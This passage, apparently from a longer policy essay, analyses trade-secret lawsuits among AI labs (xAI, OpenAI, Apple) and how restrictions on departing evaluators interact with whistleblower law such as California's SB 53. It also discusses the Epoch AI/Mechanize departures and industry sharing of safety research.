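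The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. It is unclear what happened to the order after that or how the case against Li ended. OpenAI withdrew its offer and Li never worked there, so he lost the job because of the dispute, even though the order had still left him a way to take it.

### Why the case against OpenAI failed

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting eight xAI employees as part of a scheme to get xAI's secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the main allegations, which are that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and downloaded xAI material while they negotiated. OpenAI replied that before Fraiture joined, he had deleted whatever he took.

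Lin dismissed the claims on 24 February 2026. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, and xAI lost because even then they would not have shown wrongdoing by OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to the Daily Journal. She added that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees.

The judge gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

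The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to The Next Web (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI was lagging in reinforcement learning techniques (methods of training a model by rewarding good answers) that Li understood, and that it wanted secrets related to Grok 4. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that any employer that asked could be liable if courts treated such questions as encouragement to steal.

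Under the ruling, a rival may ask Ruth at interview what she worked on and how she approaches a hard elicitation problem, even though such questions would worry her old lab. If she answers too fully, she may have broken her own promises, but the question alone does not make the rival liable.

xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. Since he never started work there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took. Beck Reed Riden suggests that companies keep this in mind when they decide which order to seek first. A lab that cares mainly about containing hazardous know-how should still go after the individual at once, because keeping the files from the rival matters more to it than winning damages from the rival later.

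### Apple against OpenAI

The largest current case concerns hardware. Apple sued OpenAI, its subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026. According to Mondaq, Apple alleges that one of the two, an engineer named Chang Liu, kept his work laptop, used a flaw in Apple's login system to get back into its network after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. It alleges that the other, Tang Tan, now OpenAI's hardware chief, told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" and design files to interviews. In August Apple claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

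OpenAI denies all wrongdoing. MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published messages that it says show Apple staff asking Liu for help finding files after he had left, and one colleague being directed to transfer files from his iCloud account. If the messages are genuine, Liu may have been helping former colleagues in some of the cases that look like theft in an access log.

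Apple asked the court for orders against acquiring, using or disclosing its secrets, and for the return of its material. It did not ask the court to bar Liu or Tan from working at OpenAI, and it probably had little choice, since both companies have their headquarters in California.

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to have 14 employees' devices copied, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since said that OpenAI was "ordered" to stop using its information. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but Davila can enforce the agreement, so the difference affects publicity more than Apple's protection. He has not yet decided whether anyone took or used a trade secret.

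On 27 November OpenAI countersued Apple. It alleges that an employee who joined from Apple and went back after six months sent more than a hundred confidential files to his personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. It also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working with OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple denies the claims, calling them "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance" of its own case, as quoted by Hines (2026) in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*. As of December 2026 both companies' claims are pending. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives a trial date of 19 July 2027.

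OpenAI argues that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft, which is much the same argument that worked against xAI. But Apple's allegations are more specific. xAI complained of a presentation about past work, whereas Apple says interviewers asked for physical parts and files. Davila has ordered OpenAI to hand over the guides and checklists it used for interviewing candidates from Apple. If OpenAI used them to instruct interviewers to ask for confidential details, Apple will have the evidence of OpenAI's own conduct that xAI lacked.

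### Suing on suspicion

An employer that sues without such evidence may have to pay the other side's legal fees. FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, bought a company for $185 million and later sued two of its former officers, who were planning a competing business. At trial, nobody disputed that they had no funding, staff, premises, product or customers. FLIR's chief executive testified that the company could not tolerate "a direct competitive threat" from them. In *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009), a California appeals court upheld an award of about $1.64 million in legal fees against FLIR.

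According to IPWatchdog, two later employers made similar mistakes. After losing a bid to a company that had hired some of its staff, the contractor SASCO assumed the staff had taken secrets and sued without a forensic investigation. SASCO had to pay about $485,000. Cypress Semiconductor sued over a list of its touchscreen engineers' names, although anyone could have compiled it from patents and an industry website.

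California allows these fee awards only when a claim is baseless and the plaintiff pursued it in bad faith. The federal Act also has a bad-faith rule, but courts apply it differently. In a 2022 New York case, the judge refused to award fees even though the plaintiff's claims lacked evidence, because the defendants had not sufficiently shown that the plaintiff acted in bad faith. A lab that sues in good faith on weak evidence is therefore more likely to lose than to have to pay the other side's fees.

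Even $1.64 million is a small sum for a frontier lab, so the fee rule does little to deter lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit may frighten a researcher much more. OpenAI said xAI's request for a six-month pause was an attempt to "bully" former employees, and it now accuses Apple of trying to intimidate staff who are thinking of leaving. OpenAI is the hiring company in both disputes, so it has an interest in making these accusations. Still, a researcher who has watched Li lose a job offer might reasonably stay put, or a rival might hire someone else, whether or not a court would have granted an order.

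### Bringing evaluation know-how to court

Employers have won in California when they could show what a departing employee did. In *Mattson Technology v. Applied Materials* (2023), an engineer had emailed himself documents marked confidential and then lied about it in two exit interviews. The appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against him and his new employer. In *Applied Medical v. Jarrells* (2024), an employee collected files in a folder called "Good Stuff", loaded them onto his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. A jury found him and the new employer liable.

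Those cases suggest how a California court might respond to different versions of Ruth's story. These are predictions, because no published ruling seems to concern an evaluator.

| What her old lab can prove | Likely response |
|---|---|
| She copied the private tasks to her own account | Orders to return them and not to use them, and perhaps a temporary bar on related work |
| She described the simulated attack in a message to a new colleague | An order against further disclosure or use |
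| The rival began building a network simulation a month after she arrived | Dismissal, unless the lab has something more |
| She diagnoses failed runs unusually well | None |

The second case is the closest to what the lab fears, and a court could act on it, but the message is on the rival's servers. If Ruth told her colleague over lunch instead, there is no message to find. A company normally gets such messages through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, but a judge may dismiss the case before then, as xAI's experience shows. Unless someone at the rival comes forward, the old lab may never have enough evidence to start.

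A court can sometimes infer from a competitor's product that it used a trade secret. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), the self-driving company WeRide sued a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another employee left WeRide to join it. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed that independently in the time, and the court granted an injunction. In another case, the defendant's software had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's. A lab can vary harmless details in each evaluator's copy of a task, and those details would provide similar evidence if the rival ever published the task.

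AI makes this kind of inference harder, as Beck Reed Riden points out, because labs often release models with new abilities and outsiders can't see where those abilities came from. Evaluation know-how is even harder to trace, because a better test may change nothing that a customer would notice, and a team of good engineers can build a new harness in weeks.

### Naming the secret

Under California procedure, a company that sues over a trade secret must identify it with reasonable particularity before discovery begins. The rule stops an employer from accusing a former employee in general terms and then searching the rival's files for something that fits. Apple ran into a similar problem in federal court when it sought early evidence about "Apple Originated Information" and Judge Davila found the definition too amorphous. He gave Apple five days to confer with the other side and submit a narrower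 one, according to *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026).

Ruth's lab would have a harder time describing its secret precisely. "Results of our hacking tests" is too vague, but "our unreleased model completed a simulated network attack" reveals the whole secret. A test suite is easier to describe, since the lab can identify the files by name and keep their contents sealed.

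Courts can seal documents and limit who reads them, usually to the lawyers, the judge's staff and outside experts. That would keep the result out of the newspapers, but perhaps a dozen more people would learn it, and the experts might well be evaluators who consult for other labs. If the lab won, someone at the rival would also have to learn exactly what the rival was forbidden to use, which would confirm Ruth's hint if the rival had only half understood it.

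The weakness in the safety filter would be the worst thing to litigate, because a precise description of it could work as instructions for an attack. By contrast, the lab couldn't describe Ruth's knack for diagnosing failed runs except by naming her as the person who has it.

A court order may also come too late. xAI got its order against Li 22 days after it found the copying, helped by an alleged written confession. Apple waited 96 days from filing its lawsuit to OpenAI's agreement. If Ruth's lab learned of a leak on 1 April and moved as fast as xAI, it would have an order on 23 April, eight days before it planned to publish the result. At Apple's pace, it would wait until July. Even by 23 April, the rival's staff would have heard the news, and a judge could hardly order them to stop believing that a network test was worth running.

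## Checking restrictions against whistleblower rights and safety benefits

A lab may be tempted to write tighter restrictions into its contracts because a court order may come too late to protect a secret. But tighter restrictions can also stop an evaluator from reporting a danger, or keep a good testing method from another lab that needs it. The lab should check for both problems before anyone signs.

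Suppose Ruth's lab had drafted a term forbidding evaluators to tell anyone outside the company about a weakness in a safety filter until the company fixed it. The term covers one kind of secret and is meant to be temporary, so Ruth could still do her job elsewhere. But if the lab decided the fix was too expensive, the term would never end, and as written it would forbid her to tell even the government.

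### Reports that a contract can't forbid

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosing a secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer has to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. If it doesn't, it can still sue under the Act, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages for deliberate misappropriation.

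The clause would help Ruth only if she suspected that her lab was breaking the law, and a leaky safety filter may be legal. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, goes further for people in jobs like hers. It added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code (available on FindLaw), which bars a "frontier developer" from making or enforcing a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety." The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief but doesn't need proof.

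LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The protected employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, so Ruth should be covered. These protections would not cover an evaluator at a small start-up whose models used less computing power than the threshold.

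California law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), the risk must be foreseeable and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. Even a large cyberattack does not count if a person directs it.

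So what Ruth may report depends on what gets past the filter.

| What Ruth discloses | To whom | Could her contract forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter lets users get expert help with a biological weapon | California's attorney general | No, if she has reasonable cause to think the danger is catastrophic |
| The filter lets criminals get help with hacking | The attorney general | Possibly, unless she also suspects a violation of law |
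| The lab is breaking its own published safety framework | The attorney general | No, since SB 53 makes large developers follow their frameworks |
| Any of these | A newspaper, METR or a rival lab | Usually yes |

The last row follows from Section 1107.1, which protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. The section does not protect a message to METR, whatever the message contains.

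It is also unclear whether Ruth would keep this protection after she left, because the section mentions employees but not former employees. Her lab can remove the doubt by stating in every confidentiality agreement that signers may report to the government at any time. This would do the lab very little harm, since a confidential report to the attorney general doesn't give competitors any information.

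An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees. The state's penalty is at most $10,000 per violation. LawAI considers that far too small to deter a large developer and thinks an employee's lawsuit could be a more effective deterrent.

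Congress may override some of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November she was reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws. It is unclear how either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower section.

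### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It would protect people who report security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger.

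The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. It could well be reintroduced, since Democrats will control both chambers by then and three of the six senators listed as sponsors in the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* are Democrats. Until the bill passes, neither labs nor their evaluators should assume that federal law protects the evaluators.

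### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, because he wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology. After press coverage, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise.

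The promise not to criticize the lab did nothing to contain hazardous know-how. Someone who had signed it could have explained a weakness in a safety filter to a rival without breaking it, as long as she didn't criticize the lab. Her confidentiality agreement already prohibited that disclosure. But she would have broken the promise by calling a published system card careless, even though that reveals no secret. A lab can test any new term by asking what it forbids that the confidentiality agreement doesn't already cover. If the answer is mostly criticism, the term protects the lab's reputation but does nothing for safety.

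The penalty was also unusually harsh because Kokotajlo stood to lose pay for work he had already done, whereas an employee who forfeits unvested shares loses pay for future work. Few people can afford to refuse such terms, and the public would never learn what those who accepted them were withholding.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly fixes the second problem, but it would not help someone who wanted to warn the public directly, as Kokotajlo did.

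Such terms may also discourage private reports. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages people who want to approach the federal government. Someone who has promised never to criticise her old employer may not realise that she can still contact the attorney general, which is a good reason to state that right in the agreement.

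### Why movement can make testing better

A contract term that complies with every whistleblower law can still do harm if it keeps good testing inside one company. When Ruth trimmed the tool's output in her third week, the rival's test became more accurate. If the broken test had been hiding a dangerous ability, her job change might have prevented a bad release.

Free movement also stops a few labs from keeping all the experienced evaluators. If evaluators couldn't change employers, a newer lab would have to train its own while continuing to release models. An evaluator who can leave for a rival also has some leverage over a manager who ignores her results.

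This argument is stronger if labs are holding back safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post by a participant in the research programme MATS, calls this "safety hoarding" when it is done for commercial gain. A lab might want to be the only one that business customers trust, or to comply with a new law before its rivals can. It might even hide a safety technique it finds too expensive to use, so nobody can criticise it for not using it.

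The post states that parts of it are speculative, and the testimony it collects is mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risks, though he added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Two Anthropic researchers said that publication was decided case by case. Some of the unpublished work is probably routine engineering that nobody had time to write up.

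Evidence of the motive is better in the self-driving car industry. The post cites a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies don't share crash data. One reason was that companies saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI labs could easily see it the same way, but the study doesn't show that they do.

Job moves only partly remedy hoarding, because Ruth's confidentiality agreement would still cover a valuable technique her old lab has deliberately kept secret.

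### Why it can also speed up AI

The same skill helps people build more capable products, as OpenAI's two harness settings do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, had the same effect on a much larger scale. Researchers intended it to align models with what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for more capabilities work. People still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

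Easy hiring may also weaken a lab's reason to train its own evaluators. The closed-door post mentions a possible benefit of hoarding, which is that it forces each lab to build its own safety team. That team would understand the work more deeply and take resources away from capabilities. A lab that can recruit Ruth whenever a regulator asks difficult questions may not build one. The benefit is rather speculative, though, because a careless lab might go without a safety team even if hiring were hard.

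Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. One useful measure would be the time between a model's release and the lab's discovery that the model can do something dangerous. For example, without Ruth, a rival lab might release a model in week 20 and discover in week 24 that the model can break into company networks. Customers would then have had access for four weeks to an ability the lab didn't know about. The table shows how hiring Ruth might change this. All the dates are invented.

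| What the rival does | Release | Discovery | Weeks of unknown danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't hire her | Week 20 | Week 24 | 4 |
| Hires her for testing only | Week 20 | Week 15 | 0 |
| Hires her for product work only | Week 18 | Week 24 | 6 |
| Hires her and uses her for both | Week 18 | Week 15 | 0 |

People will disagree about the last row even if they accept the figures. There, the lab finds the danger before release, but the model comes out two weeks sooner. Someone who mainly fears careless releases would welcome that outcome, while someone who thinks the pace of AI development is itself the danger would count the two weeks as a loss.

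Labs know these dates for their own models. UK AISI or a similar body could collect them in confidence and compare labs that had just hired an experienced evaluator with similar labs that had not. It would also need to know how the new hires spent their time. If most of them were doing product work within a year, the safety case for free movement would be much weaker.

The results would be shaky because there are so few frontier labs, and labs that hire evaluators may already be more careful than others. Britain's planned noncompete reform could provide a cleaner test if it frees many of DeepMind's evaluators to move at the same time.

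Without that evidence, a lab should prefer restrictions that depend on how a person uses their knowledge. Screening can keep Ruth off product work that overlaps with her old lab's secrets while she continues to improve the rival's tests, whereas a noncompete would stop both kinds of work.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Independent evaluators raise a harder problem, because people share information with them on the understanding that they are not competitors. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies AI trends and runs evaluations. In 2025, three of its staff, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work and builds training environments for AI agents.

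In the online argument that followed, one critic said their departure had damaged trust the whole field depends on. Forecasting and evaluation organisations need staff with different views to counter bias, and outsiders must be able to talk to them freely. Both become harder if people can join, learn from colleagues who worry about AI, and then use that knowledge to make money by speeding up AI development. The critic wanted such organisations to hire more carefully and the field to discuss a professional norm against using knowledge this way. Another participant pointed out that many professions already limit how members may use information.

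An Epoch employee replied that this attitude would produce an intellectual bubble. The employee thought it would be bad for people concerned about AI safety to rely only on forecasts from those who already agreed with them. The critic accepted that stricter hiring could have this effect but still thought the departures had done real harm.

Someone else asked what information the three had misused. The critic answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI, which is an objection to their new company and doesn't identify anything they disclosed. The same questioner distinguished a doctor's duty, which covers specific facts about patients, from a general duty never to use what you learn against the interests of whoever taught you. The general duty would also bind people who leave OpenAI because they think it is unsafe, so they could use their experience only in ways OpenAI approved.

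That is a strong reason to reject the broad norm. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, would break it whenever he used his experience in a way that Anthropic disliked. But the objection does not rule out a narrow norm. An evaluation organisation could require its staff to keep each lab's unpublished results confidential after they leave, and to report immediately when they accept a job at a lab, so that other labs can stop showing them new material. Those rules would apply equally to someone joining Mechanize and someone joining a regulator.

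Even the narrow norm wouldn't cover general skill. One participant observed that people can't really stop themselves from using what they know, and that subtle uses are almost impossible to police. An organisation that worries about the skill itself has to address that through its choice of projects. Some participants thought Epoch's real mistake was running projects that might do more harm than good no matter who worked on them, such as evaluations of how well AI can operate a computer.

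### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators may soon learn much more about AI companies' systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no similar commitment.

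The contracts for these evaluators matter a great deal because California's whistleblower law, SB 53, does not protect evaluators as it protects employees. LawAI points out that the law covers neither contractors nor evaluation companies. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, a non-disclosure agreement can stop an outside assessor from reporting a catastrophic risk to the company's board or a regulator, or from warning the public when mass harm is imminent. An embedded evaluator could therefore find the same danger as an employee and have much less right to report it.

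A lab that is serious about its pledge should give embedded evaluators the right to report dangers to the government without the lab's permission. It should also set a deadline for reviewing anything that they or former staff want to publish. The evaluators' duty of confidentiality after they leave should cover named secrets, as Ruth's does, since they may go on to test a competitor's models. A promise never to work for that competitor would probably be void in California, because section 16600 isn't limited to employees.

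In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A certifying body would be a natural place to agree on the narrow norm and decide what happens to people who break it. It could do both without judging whether a member's next employer is good for the world.

### Sharing methods without waiting for a resignation

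A lab that wants its rivals to test well can share safety research with them without waiting for Ruth to leave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023, acts as a go-between for this sharing. According to the closed-door post, the forum drafted an agreement in March 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed. They committed to sharing information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI".

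This kind of agreement suits the facts in Ruth's inventory. Her lab could warn every member about the weak filter in an afternoon, while a job move would inform only one of them. The lab can also leave out harness settings that would mainly improve a rival's product, but it can leave out embarrassing results just as easily. Public descriptions of the agreement don't appear to include methods for dealing with a dangerous ability once a lab has found it, and they don't make clear how binding the commitment is.

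Skill is harder to share in a document, but evaluators can pass some of it on by testing models together. Felstead discusses the 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic as an example of what labs can do. The two companies tested only public models, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract antitrust scrutiny.

Existing statutes reduce that risk for some projects. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could help with a joint test but not with a joint pause. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some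 safety research, but would prefer Congress to add an explicit one for AI. Congress has had to extend the 2015 act's expiry date, so a lab should also check that the act is still in force.

A new exemption would face opposition. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the whistleblower bill's sponsors, flatly rejected the idea at a hearing on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also objected to AI companies "colluding any further". The lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating a slowdown will probably also make the labs' lawyers more nervous about any joint project.

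The labs could start small, perhaps with a two-day workshop on diagnosing failed runs, using a public model and tasks written for the workshop. It would not restrict anyone's output or reveal unreleased results. Everyone attending, including the rival's evaluators, would learn some of what the rival can now get only by hiring Ruth.
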